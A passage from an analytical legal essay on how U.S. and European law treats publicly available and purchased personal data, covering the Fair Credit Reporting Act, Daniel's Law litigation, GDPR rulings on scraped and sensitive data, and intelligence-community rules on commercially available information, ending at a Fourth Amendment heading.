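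The Fair Credit Reporting Act limits how background-check companies report public records. If a court file shows that police arrested a man nine years ago and prosecutors dropped the case, anyone may read the file and a newspaper may print it, but a background-check company generally may not include the arrest in a report for an employer. The act excludes most arrests after seven years, except in reports for jobs paying $75,000 or more. Convictions have no federal time limit. When a report for an employer contains public records that could hurt someone's chances of getting a job, the company must either tell the person at the time or maintain strict procedures to keep the records complete and up to date. People can also see their files and dispute errors.

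Unlike exemptions for public records, these duties address the risk that an accurate public record will mislead. For example, an arrest record may omit that the charges were dismissed, or belong to someone else with the same name. The act requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", whether the information comes from a courthouse or a bank.

The weakness of the Fair Credit Reporting Act is that its coverage depends on what the information is for. People-search sites commonly tell customers not to use their profiles to choose tenants or employees, and so claim not to be consumer reporting agencies, but regulators look at how a company behaves. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle federal allegations that it had marketed its profiles to recruiters without following the act. A site that sells only to customers who are curious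 about their neighbours is largely outside the act, even if its information is wrong.

The act has also survived a challenge based on *Sorrell*. In *King v. General Information Services* (2012), a background-check company argued that it had a First Amendment right to report old arrests from public records. A federal trial court in Pennsylvania applied a less demanding test than it would have for political speech and upheld the act's time limit on reporting them. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a law is more likely to survive such a challenge if it regulates how companies use facts to make decisions about people and does not restrict general publication.

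In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed extending the act to many more data brokers. Companies that sold information about people's income, credit history, credit scores or debt payments would usually have counted as consumer reporting agencies, regardless of how the buyer used it. The proposal also covered the names, addresses and Social Security numbers that credit bureaus collect for their reports. Brokers have long bought this identifying information, known as credit header data, to build profiles and keep addresses current. Under the proposal, a bureau could have sold it only for purposes the act allows. A broker could still have sold an address taken from a deed without such a purpose, unless the address went into a consumer report.

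The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under new leadership. It considered the rule unnecessary at that time and inconsistent with its current reading of the act. The act did not change, so brokers whose customers use their data to screen tenants or job applicants still have to comply with it.

### Daniel's Law

New Jersey's Daniel's Law protects certain home addresses even if they appear in public records. In 2020 a lawyer looked up Judge Esther Salas's address online, went to her house, killed her son Daniel and critically wounded her husband. The law covers current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, along with immediate family who live with them. It protects phone numbers only if they are unpublished, but has no such requirement for addresses.

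After a covered person sends a company written notice, the company has ten business days to stop disclosing the person's address. If it does not, it owes at least $1,000 per violation. Disclosure includes keeping an address in an available database, even if nobody searches it. People can assign their claims, and about 19,000 have assigned theirs to Atlas Data Privacy, a company that helps them send notices and shares any damages. A broker that ignored notices from all of them would owe at least $19 million.

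In *Kratovil*, a journalist obtained the home address of New Brunswick's police director through a public records request. The custodian first redacted the address and later released it, which the city called an error. The New Jersey Supreme Court still treated the address as lawfully obtained, much as the U.S. Supreme Court had treated the name in the pressroom in *Florida Star*. The New Jersey court upheld Daniel's Law partly because no duty arose until the director sent a notice, and the journalist could still report that the director lived in Cape May, two hours' drive from the city he served.

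The data brokers' case challenges Daniel's Law as a whole. A federal trial court rejected the challenge in 2024 after reading into the law a requirement that a company be at least negligent before it owes damages. On appeal, in the Third Circuit's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas doubted that the federal court could settle how to read a state statute and referred the question to New Jersey. He noted that *Florida Star* had counted automatic liability against Florida's law, so Daniel's Law might fail even a relatively lenient constitutional test if it doesn't require fault. Companies might also remove more than the law requires to avoid missing the deadline. But he acknowledged that the law might discourage little other speech, since whether something is a covered person's home address is clear and objective.

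On August 12, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court held unanimously in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that a company can owe actual damages under Daniel's Law without being at fault. The legislature had included a "reasonable person" standard in 2020 and removed it in 2022, and the court refused to restore it. The court also rejected the state attorney general's argument that the notice and ten-day period amount to a negligence standard. It left the law's constitutionality to the Third Circuit. In Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*, First Amendment experts said the decision had probably doomed the law.

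Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, has since struck down West Virginia's version. *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the court ruled on October 27 that the statute restricted speech based on its content and made brokers liable in too many circumstances. West Virginia required companies to get officials' permission before publishing those officials' details, and officials could sue without first sending a notice. The ruling is a warning for New Jersey but does not decide its case, because New Jersey's law is easier to defend on both points.

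The courts also disagree about which test to use. The trial court in the West Virginia case applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for laws that restrict speech. An extract from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, shows that the court refused to follow the federal trial court in New Jersey, which had used the privacy test from *Florida Star*. The choice may matter less than the litigants suggest, because in *Kratovil* the New Jersey court read the *Florida Star* test as requiring the least restrictive effective means, which is close to strict scrutiny.

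The experts may be too pessimistic about the law. A company that has received a notice knows whose address it must remove and by when, so the notice largely serves the same purpose as a fault requirement. It does not protect a company that tries to comply but fails, for example because a natural disaster delays it. This is a real defect, but the legislature could fix it by restoring the words it deleted in 2022.

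Daniel's Law remains in force for now. In April 2026 a federal court upheld it as applied to Sterling Data, a Democratic fundraising company, even though the law restricted political speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026). The Third Circuit has yet to rule on the brokers' challenge. In September it refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lower court during the appeal, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

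## European law: public data stays protected

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, has no general exemption for public information. A company that copies someone's name from a public web page therefore has duties to that person. Public availability still affects what the company may do with the information, mainly through a balancing test and one exception for sensitive data.

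Two articles of the GDPR imply that it covers public data. Article 14 requires a company that obtained personal data indirectly to say whether it came from publicly accessible sources. Article 9 lets companies use sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", an exception that would be unnecessary if the regulation did not cover public data. Hengesbaugh, in *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, advises companies not to expect European regulators to treat "publicly available" data as exempt.

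### Finland's published incomes

In Finland, income tax records are public documents. Anyone can ask the tax authorities for a person's name, municipality, and earned and unearned income. The company Satakunnan Markkinapörssi collected these records every year and printed extracts in a newspaper, which listed about 1.2 million people by municipality and income bracket. The income threshold for inclusion was mostly between €10,000 and €13,500 a year, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, a university project on speech law, so the lists covered many people on ordinary wages. A sister company, Satamedia, ran a service that let customers text a person's name and municipality and receive that person's income for about €2.

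Finland's data protection law did not apply to files that contained only unaltered material from the media, an exemption that seemed to cover the text-message service. The EU's highest court (CJEU) rejected that exemption in *Veropörssi* (2008), often called *Satakunnan*. The directive that preceded the GDPR had a closed list of exclusions, and published information was not on it. The court added that a general exemption for such information "would largely deprive the directive of its effect", because a government could remove people's protection by publishing their data.

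That last argument works well for tax records but less well for a post that someone chose to make public. An exemption limited to what people publish about themselves, like part of Colorado's, would not let a government remove anyone's protection. The closed list of exclusions is the stronger reason, and the GDPR also has a closed list that does not exclude public data.

*Satakunnan* also addresses private compilers, which *Reporters Committee* did not. European data protection law applies to a company that compiles public facts, even if every item is open to inspection.

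### Copying an open profile

Suppose a woman in Lyon has a profile that anyone can read, with her name, picture, employer and posts about running. A company copies it into a database it sells to recruiters.

Before copying anything, the company needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task or legitimate interests. It can't claim that she consented by leaving her profile open. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, rejects that argument in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), issued for consultation in July. A missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent either. A private company that copies profiles will therefore usually rely on legitimate interests, the basis that allows processing without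 consent if it is necessary and the person's interests do not outweigh it.

Under Article 14, the company must then tell her who it is, why it wants her data, its legal basis, what kinds of data it holds, where it got them and what rights she has. It must do this within a month, or by the time it first contacts her or passes her data to a recruiter, if that is sooner.

Article 14(5)(b) excuses a company from telling people individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company must weigh that effort against the effect on people of not knowing, considering how many people there are, how old the data is and what safeguards it has adopted. If it relies on this exception, it must still publish the information, for example on its website.

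In one EDPB example, a developer collects posts going back 20 years from thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers, and need not contact each of them. In another, a developer collects recent discussions among 5,000 people, along with their full names and email addresses, and must contact each person. The company with the Lyon profile looks more like the second developer, since it knows who she is and can probably message her.

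The more people's data a company copies, the more easily it can argue that it cannot notify them all and so qualifies for the exception. The EDPB tries to limit this by warning that companies should not routinely rely on the exception for purposes other than archiving, research or statistics.

Once the woman knows about the database, she can ask for a copy of her data. If the company relies on legitimate interests, she can also object for reasons specific to her situation, perhaps because a former partner is looking for her. The company must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. If she objects to its use for direct marketing, the company must stop that use whatever her reasons. If her objection succeeds, she can generally have the data erased, but there are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

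These rights can apply to a copy even when the original stays public. The CJEU's *Protection of personal data* (2024), a fact sheet on the court's rulings, describes a Spanish man who complained in 2010 that a Google search for his name led to two 1998 newspaper pages announcing an auction to recover his debts. Spain's regulator let the newspaper keep the pages, which it had published lawfully, but told Google to remove them from its index. In 2014 the CJEU agreed that a search engine may have to drop links from the results for a person's name even if the page is lawful. The man regained some practical obscurity, although anyone who searched the newspaper's archive could still find the notice.

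### The legitimate-interests test

Under Article 6(1)(f), a company must meet three conditions: it must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the person's interests and rights must not override the company's interest.

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Making money can qualify, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Summary of 2024's key CJEU data protection judgments*. This condition is rarely a serious obstacle. The recruitment company, for example, could say that it wants to help employers find candidates.

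The necessity requirement is stricter. The CJEU asks whether the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that intrude less on people's rights, a test reproduced in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) on the website of the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). A recruitment database may need the woman's employer and job title, but it does not need her running times.

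The balance between the two sides depends on how private the data is, what the company will do with it, what could happen to the person, what safeguards exist and what people can reasonably expect. According to Morgan Lewis' *GDPR* (2024), a law firm's summary of EDPB guidance, the expectations that count are those of the "average" person, not those of one unusually cautious or careless user.

Public availability affects what people can expect to happen to their data. Someone with an open professional profile can expect strangers to read it, and perhaps a recruiter to write to her, but that does not mean she expects a broker to keep every version for ten years, match it with her purchases and sell the result. The EDPB also points out that some people do not know their data is online, and that telling people about a use does not by itself make it one they should expect.

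Under the CJEU's 2011 ruling in *ASNEF*, the fact that data is public counts in favour of a company that wants to use it, but does not settle whether the use is lawful. Spain had let companies rely on legitimate interests only for data from public sources. The court ruled that Spain could not impose this condition, because it left no room to weigh the facts of each case. But the court accepted that using data from non-public sources is a more serious intrusion, since the company learns something about a person's private life that it could not otherwise have known.

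The balancing test resembles Nissenbaum's contextual integrity and can likewise be criticized as vague. A company can be nearly certain that a California deed is exempt, but it can only estimate how a European regulator would apply the test to a database of profiles.

### Sensitive data "manifestly made public"

The GDPR generally prohibits the processing of genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. The prohibition applies whatever a company's purpose is, and even if the information is wrong. Article 9(2) lists the exceptions, which include explicit consent and, in point (e), data "manifestly made public by the data subject" (the person the data is about).

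Article 9(2)(e) of the GDPR lifts only the special prohibition on processing sensitive data. A company that copies a woman's public post about her union membership still needs a legal basis, has to inform her and must respond if she objects. The California Consumer Privacy Act would not cover the same post.

*Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023) is the main ruling on what the exception covers. Many outside websites include Meta's tools, such as the Like button. When a Facebook user visited a gay dating site or a political party's site that had these tools, Meta could record the visit and link it to the user's account. In February 2019, Germany's competition authority ordered Meta to stop combining such data without consent. Meta sued, and a court in Düsseldorf asked the CJEU whether users had made the data public by visiting the sites, typing information into them or clicking the buttons.

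The CJEU held that visiting a site never makes the visit public, because the user expects at most that the site's operator and certain partners will know about it. A click or an entry in a form becomes public only if the user explicitly chose beforehand to make it accessible to "an unlimited number of persons". If the site has privacy settings, the user must have chosen them with full knowledge of the facts. If it has none, the user must have explicitly agreed, after receiving clear information from the site, that anyone with access to it could see the data. The court also held that people can make public only data about themselves. If a friend posts that the woman in Lyon has cancer, the exception does not apply to her.

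The German court still had to check whether Facebook's users had a real choice. The CJEU did not rule on ordinary posts on a user's own page, though its reasoning seems to extend to them. Someone who switches a post from "friends" to "public" has probably met the test. It is less clear whether someone who never changed a default public setting has met it, since the CJEU required a clear affirmative action.

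This creates a difficulty for anyone else who copies the page, because they can see that a post is open but not whether its author chose or understood that setting. Unlike California's reasonable-basis test, the European exception depends on what the author actually intended, and a company that copies the post has to prove that its processing was lawful.

### A remark in Vienna

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned being gay at a public panel discussion in Vienna on February 12, 2019, to criticise how Facebook handled personal data, including his own. The European Commission's office in Austria had invited him, and the event was streamed and later appeared as a podcast and on YouTube. He had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, but Meta had been able to identify his interest in the subject from data about his activity on other sites and apps, and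 could use this to target advertising at him.

Schrems had been suing Meta since 2014, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether the remark allowed the company to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), it did not. The Austrian court had to decide whether he had manifestly made his orientation public, but even if he had, that would not entitle Meta to process other data about it collected elsewhere. The CJEU also held that a platform may not use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type.

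Under the ruling, the exception covers only the specific data a person has made public, not all data on the same topic. If a politician announces a diagnosis on television, the exception does not extend to her pharmacy records. Under a broader reading, people who spoke publicly about themselves would have lost protection for related data. This would have been especially harmful to people criticising a company that already held such data.

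The law is less clear on what a company may do with the remark itself. According to noyb's *CJEU* (2024), a statement from the campaign group that Schrems founded, the court limited the use of public data to the purposes for which people published it. This goes further than the holding, which concerns only data other than the remark. Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advised the court in the case, had come closer to noyb's position. According to SCL's *Public statement by social network user about sexual orientation*, a report from a technology law society, his opinion was that the remark could be manifestly public and still not be available for personalised advertising. That is probably right, since Meta would need a legal basis for the advertising in any case.

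Austria's Supreme Court gave its final judgment on November 26, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court gives one man total access to his Meta data*. It ordered Meta to stop showing Schrems personalised advertising without valid consent and to give him all the data it held about him. According to noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025), the litigation cost more than €200,000 and won €500 in damages. Few people whose profiles a company has copied could afford to enforce their rights this way.

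### Households and journalists

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", such as writing letters or keeping an address book. A man who looks up his new neighbour's profile out of curiosity has no GDPR duties to her. If he posts her data on an open website, he loses the exemption because he is making the data available to an unlimited number of people. The exemption does not cover the company that runs the website or search tool he uses.

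The CJEU interprets the exemption narrowly. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put up a camera after repeated attacks on his house, and the recordings helped identify two suspects. One of them complained, and the Czech regulator fined Ryneš. According to the CJEU's fact sheet, the exemption did not cover him because the camera also filmed a public space. The filming could still be lawful, since protecting one's home can be a legitimate interest.

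Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and to create exemptions for journalism where necessary, so protection for reporters varies from country to country. In *Satakunnan*, the European Court of Justice took a broad view of who counts as a journalist. The exemption covers people outside the established media, those who publish for profit and those who use text messages instead of paper, as long as their sole object is to disclose "information, opinions or ideas" to the public.

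The Finnish companies seemed to have a good argument under that description, but they lost when the case returned to Finland. The Supreme Administrative Court decided that publishing the tax records in bulk was not journalism, and the data protection board prohibited it. The companies then complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears claims under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017), the court found no violation of their freedom of expression. The companies could still publish tax information, though not on that scale.

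A U.S. court applying *Florida Star* would probably have reached the opposite result, because the companies had lawfully obtained accurate information that the government had made public. Under the Strasbourg ruling, the quantity of public data can justify a restriction that would be much harder to defend for a single item. The ruling does not set a number at which reporting becomes bulk publication, so a newspaper that wants to list its region's 5,000 highest earners has to judge the risk for itself.

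### Complying at web scale

Critics object that nobody can follow these rules while copying a large part of the web. A company that collects a billion pages does not know who appears in them, so it cannot write to those people or weigh their individual circumstances. Sensitive data makes the problem worse. *Caught in the web*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes collecting some as practically unavoidable in large-scale scraping. Under the Meta ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies. One person's medical history in a forum could therefore bring a very large dataset under the prohibition.

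*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal blog post from Privacy World, credits the EDPB with acknowledging that a company may not know what it has collected, but argues that the board does not always adjust its demands to account for this.

The regulators reply that a company must follow the law even when doing so is difficult, and that the law already makes some allowance for scale. A company can use the disproportionate-effort exception and assess it for a dataset as a whole. A company that does not need to identify people need not gather more data just to answer their requests, unless they supply enough information for it to find them. The EDPB also says that large datasets are not forbidden, but it expects companies to decide in advance what they need, leave out sites likely to hold sensitive material and filter what they collect.

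This answer is good on notice, because Article 14 itself contains the exception. It also rightly holds the company responsible, since a company that does not know what it has copied usually chose to collect without looking. The answer is weaker for sensitive data, because Article 9 has no exception for disproportionate effort. noyb reports that Austria's Supreme Court did not let Meta avoid Article 9 by arguing that it could not technically distinguish sensitive data from other data. The EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a CJEU ruling about search engines, to allow for sensitive data that scrapers collect by accident, and tells companies to check case by case whether the ruling's reasoning applies to them.

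## United States intelligence rules on public and purchased data

American intelligence agencies' rules count information as publicly available even if the public has to pay for it, and let agencies collect it more freely than most other information about Americans. A data broker's record of everywhere a person's phone went last year can therefore count as publicly available, even though that person never published it and may not know it exists. Under European law, by contrast, a company that copies an open web page still has duties to the people whose information appears on it.

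### The order, the procedures and the memorandum

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, is the basic charter for intelligence work. Section 2.3 lets agencies collect, keep and share information about "U.S. persons" (roughly citizens, permanent residents and American organisations) only under procedures that the agency's head sets and the Attorney General approves. Those procedures must let agencies collect publicly available information. The order also limits some intelligence offices mainly or entirely to open collection and public sources, so a broader definition of "public" lets those offices collect much more.

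Defense Department Manual 5240.01 contains the procedures for military intelligence, including the National Security Agency (NSA). A panel of outside advisers described the manual in a report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2022), which oversees the intelligence community. Military analysts may deliberately acquire information about Americans only if they reasonably believe that an authorised mission needs it. If the information is not publicly available, they must also, as far as practicable, take no more than is reasonably necessary. Treating a dataset as public therefore removes this limit on how much of it an agency may take.

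As a partial substitute for that limit, the manual requires the head of the agency or a delegate to decide whether to authorise a collection, and whether to add safeguards, if the volume, proportion or sensitivity of Americans' information in it creates "special circumstances". This applies even if all the information is public. The manual also counts information as public if it is generally available within a military community that civilians cannot enter.

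Intelligence Community Policy Memorandum 504 (01) adds minimum standards for purchased data that apply across the intelligence community. The memorandum, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, replaced a framework from May 2024. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the new memorandum near the end of the Biden administration. If an agency's own procedures are stricter, it must follow them.

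### Available by subscription or purchase

Under the memorandum, information is publicly available if it meets any one of seven criteria. It qualifies if someone has published or broadcast it for the public, if the public can get it on request, if it is accessible to the public online or otherwise, or if it is "available to the public by subscription or purchase". It also qualifies if a casual observer could see or hear it, if people disclose it at an open meeting, or if someone could observe it by visiting a public place or event. The definition therefore covers a county deed that anyone can request and a woman's presence at a rally, where anyone there could see her.

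Unlike California's definition, this one does not require the information to have become public lawfully. ODNI guidance from 2011 partly fills the gap by telling analysts to obtain public information lawfully. Under that guidance, for example, a bank's data does not become lawfully available when a hacker posts instructions for breaking into the bank's systems. The example does not settle what an analyst should do if the hacker posts the data itself.

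The memorandum's definition is also slightly looser than those in some of the procedures under it. The CIA's procedures and ODNI's own both specify that what a casual observer could see or hear does not include physical surveillance. Memorandum 504 (01) omits this qualification, but the CIA must still follow it.

The intelligence definition includes information available to the public by "subscription or purchase". This covers a newspaper with a paywall, which also counts as public under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley privacy rule for banks. But the bank rule includes paid sources only if they are widely distributed media. The intelligence definition has no such restriction, so it can also cover a broker's file of phone locations.

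"The public" in this definition need not include ordinary individuals. Under the CIA's procedures, purchased data may be public if a private person or corporation could acquire the same data in the same way from the same source. Data that a broker sells only to advertisers, at prices few individuals could pay, may therefore count as publicly available. Whether the people described in the data know that it is for sale does not affect the test.

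### Commercially available information

Commercially available information (CAI) overlaps with publicly available information, but neither category contains the other. CAI is mainly data of a type that companies customarily sell, lease or license to the general public or to non-governmental buyers. It also includes data that a company knowingly and voluntarily supplies for the government's exclusive use. It excludes anything the government obtains through a court order or other legal process, or from human sources.

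A location file that any corporate customer can license is both publicly available information and commercially available information (CAI). A product that a company builds only for the government is CAI but not publicly available, because no private buyer can get it. A remark at an open town meeting is publicly available but not normally CAI.

The memorandum defines both terms, but its rules depend on whether data is CAI. An agency therefore can't avoid them by showing that the data it bought was also public, whereas a business can avoid most of California's privacy act by showing that its data is public.

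### What the 2022 panel found

Haines had asked the panel to examine how the agencies used commercially available information, and the government declassified the panel's report in June 2023. The panel concluded that the old reason for treating public information as harmless no longer held. When Reagan issued his order, Americans understood that the phone book and the *New York Times* were public, and they could get an unlisted number and usually stay out of the newspaper. By 2022, brokers were selling information about nearly everyone, which few people understood and even fewer could avoid. The government could once have obtained such information only by targeting a particular person, if at all.

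Removing names from such data gives limited protection. The panel cited a *New York Times* investigation of more than 50 billion location records from the phones of over 12 million Americans. Using other public information, the reporters identified people within minutes, and they followed President Trump's movements by tracking a member of his Secret Service detail. The panel warned that someone could use similar data to identify everyone at a protest.

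The panel also found that the intelligence community did not fully know what data it was buying. Earlier attempts to find out from purchasing records had failed, so the panel recommended a catalogue that would also track data as it moved through agencies' systems. It also recommended common standards for buying and using CAI, and more precise guidance on which data is sensitive.

To protect privacy, agencies must generally use the least intrusive method that will get them the intelligence they need, and the CIA's procedures place the collection of public information in the least intrusive category. The panel objected that, because purchased data often counts as public, agencies "are essentially encouraged" to acquire it in preference to other sources. The rule ranks methods by type, so it can fail to reflect how many people each one affects. Buying the movements of a million people to find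 one suspect, for example, may invade privacy more than watching the suspect would.

The panel had no doubt that commercially available information was valuable, and it did not recommend a ban. Some of its examples raise few privacy concerns. NSA analysts used commercial data to find 49 more internet addresses associated with Cobalt Strike, a hacking tool. Homeland Security analysts searched a commercial database of academic papers and identified foreign researchers in the United States with previously unknown links to their countries' militaries. The agencies told the panel that they would be at a significant disadvantage without data that their foreign rivals can buy.

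### When purchased data is sensitive

According to ODNI's public page *Commercially Available Information*, the intelligence community accepted the panel's recommendations. The memorandum responds to the request for more precise guidance by defining a category called Sensitive CAI. Data can fall into this category only if an agency obtains it through a commercial transaction, either by paying for it or by accepting something free that would normally cost money, such as a trial.

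The data qualifies only if the agency also knows or reasonably expects that it contains a "substantial volume" of personally identifiable information about U.S. persons, or more than a minimal amount of either sensitive data or data about sensitive activities. A marketing list of names and addresses would have to be large to qualify, while a much smaller file of medical conditions could be enough.

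Sensitive data concerns race, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation, health, finances, or anything else whose disclosure could cause similar harm or embarrassment. It must be traceable to specific U.S. persons, either on its own or when matched with other available information. A file of prescriptions could therefore still be sensitive after the names are deleted.

Sensitive activities include those that establish a "pattern of life" over an extended period, such as when someone leaves home and where they sleep. They also include activities that reveal someone's affiliations, help predict what they will do, or show them exercising rights such as worship and protest. This part of the test protects everyone in the United States, including tourists and foreign students, but the rest protects only U.S. persons.

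The requirement for a commercial transaction leaves a large gap. A million open social media posts may be Sensitive CAI if an agency buys them from a broker, but not if it scrapes them itself, however much they reveal about people's politics. The Defense Department's rule on special circumstances could still apply if a military agency scraped the posts.

The memorandum also excludes newspapers, books, public filings and "similar documents or databases", whether or not they require a subscription. The exclusion makes sense for a single deed or court file but is harder to justify for a database that combines millions of them. Homeland Security analysts use CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters product built on public records, to identify people. Such products often include people's current locations and contact details. If an agency treats CLEAR as a similar database under the memorandum, it needs none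 of the extra approvals, and practical obscurity gets no protection.

Two other exceptions depend on how the agency uses the data. A limited sample that it examines only to decide whether to buy the full dataset is not Sensitive CAI. Data for research and development can be Sensitive CAI, but the extra rules do not apply if the agency notifies ODNI beforehand and an institutional review board or similar body oversees the work. In both cases, any other use requires the full assessment. The panel noted that CAI could help train AI models, which might qualify as research. The memorandum does not specify whether using the finished model for intelligence analysis would count as another use of the data.

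### Buying the data and searching it

Before acquiring sensitive commercially available information (Sensitive CAI), an agency must establish that the data would support an authorised mission and that the agency has legal authority to acquire it. Staff then assess the data's sensitivity, source and reliability, and the risks it poses to privacy and security. They must also consider whether the agency could still do its job if it filtered or masked Americans' information. Finally, the agency must decide whether the data's value probably outweighs the risks that the agency can't reasonably reduce.

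The head of the agency must approve the purchase, or delegate the decision in writing to a sufficiently senior official. Privacy officials take part only "to the extent appropriate given operational security considerations", so an agency can leave them out of a secret purchase. In an emergency, the agency can buy the data first and complete the review promptly afterwards.

These requirements apply to both "access" and "collection". An agency accesses information if its staff view it, or gain the ability to view it, without storing it or otherwise keeping it under the intelligence community's control. An agency collects information when it receives it, even if it later discards it. For example, searching a broker's online database is access, and downloading the database is collection. If the rules covered only collection, an agency could avoid them by leaving the data on the broker's servers.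 Access also carries a risk for the agency, since the broker may be able to see whom its analysts are searching for.

Once an agency has the data, it must decide whether the existing safeguards are enough. If they are not, it must add "one or more" measures. The memorandum lists several examples, none of which is compulsory on its own. An agency might limit who can run searches, audit those searches, or mask Americans' details until a senior official approves their release. It might require written justification and senior approval for any search meant to find a known American or likely to return information about many Americans. It might also require approval for data mining, which roughly means searching for patterns without starting from a named person.

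The Defense Intelligence Agency had already adopted fairly strict controls of this kind. In January 2021 it told Congress that it moved the American phone locations in the global data it received to a separate database. Analysts needed approval from the agency's lawyers, its compliance office and its senior leaders to search that database, and had received it five times in two and a half years. Under the memorandum, another agency with the same data could choose much weaker controls.

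### Who decides what is "substantial"

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objects to how much the agencies decide for themselves. In Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), the centre's Faiza Patel points out that each agency judges what a "substantial" volume is, and that the framework does not list even location-tracking data as sensitive. Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* also criticises the 2024 version, whose definition of sensitive data it says does not mention biometric information, communications metadata or browsing history.

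The complaint about location data is only partly right for Memorandum 504 (01). Its definition of personally identifiable information gives a phone's location over an extended period as an example, if other available information could identify the phone's owner. A large file of these location histories should be Sensitive CAI, and even a modest one could qualify because it establishes patterns of life. But an agency could argue that its file is too small, covers too few days or is too hard to link to anyone. Even a short location history can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026.

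ODNI argues for flexibility on the grounds that fixed categories date quickly as the kinds of data on sale and the methods for analysing it change. In its statement on the framework, ODNI (2024) observed that data about people's activities may not seem especially sensitive on its own but can raise serious privacy concerns in aggregate. A closed list would miss such data. The agencies also have different missions, and the NSA's search for hackers' servers calls for different controls from a search for people.

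This is a good argument for a broad definition with a catch-all, but not for leaving "substantial" undefined. The Justice Department's bulk data rule sets a threshold of 10,000 people for health or financial data that Americans sell to certain foreign buyers. ODNI could set a similar number and still let agencies protect smaller files. At present, the main check is that an agency must explain itself to ODNI if it treats data as non-sensitive while knowing that another agency has treated the same or similar data as sensitive. This requirement doesn't apply if both agencies treat the data as non-sensitive.

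The more basic objection in the critique of the 2024 framework is that no category of data is off limits, and a clearer threshold would not change that. Congress and the courts have decided that the government needs a warrant or other legal process to demand some kinds of records. According to the critique, agencies should not be able to replace that decision with their own balancing of risks and benefits.

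### The rules in late 2026

The memorandum appears to remain in force. *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, an online tracker, lists a technical amendment of February 6, 2025, and ODNI's public page still presents the framework as current. That page links to the May 2024 version, so readers could mistake the older text for the current one.

In a 2024 fact sheet, ODNI promised a public report every two years on the intelligence community's use of Sensitive CAI. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, called the first report, released in September 2026, short but noted that it included new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy, along with some of their uses and spending. He called on federal law enforcement to disclose its purchases too. The memorandum covers only the intelligence community, so it does not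 apply to agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

The rules on analysing purchased data with AI have changed more. On June 5, 2026, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its framework, and issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Biden rules had covered AI systems that agencies used on CAI, though Patel thought they left agencies too much discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight. According to Just Security, Memorandum 11 requires agencies' use of AI to be consistent with civil liberties and privacy law but gives no details on how. A framework on governance and safeguards was due in September 2026, and it is unclear whether the administration has issued it.

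Detailed rules would matter because AI can make purchased data more sensitive after an agency has bought it. Older tools mostly linked datasets through shared identifiers, such as a phone number. Language models can link accounts by what people wrote and how they wrote it, and researchers have used them to match pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles. An agency might buy a file of anonymous forum posts, reasonably decide that it is not sensitive, and later use a model to identify the authors and infer their politics. Memorandum 504 (01) requires agencies to review new uses of any commercially available information, which should lead them to reconsider whether the data is sensitive, but it does not require them to finish that review before they run the model.

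## Government purchases and the Fourth Amendment

Memorandum 504 (01) sets out who inside an intelligence agency must approve a purchase of Americans' phone locations, but it does not require a judge's approval. Whether the Constitution requires a judge's approval depends on the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches by the government. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. A judge or magistrate may issue one only for a specified search and only if there is probable cause to expect evidence. If buying data is not a search, the amendment doesn't restrict it.

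Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have treated government action as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The debate over government purchases is mostly about whether people still have such an expectation once a company holds their data and offers it for sale.

### The third-party doctrine and *Carpenter*

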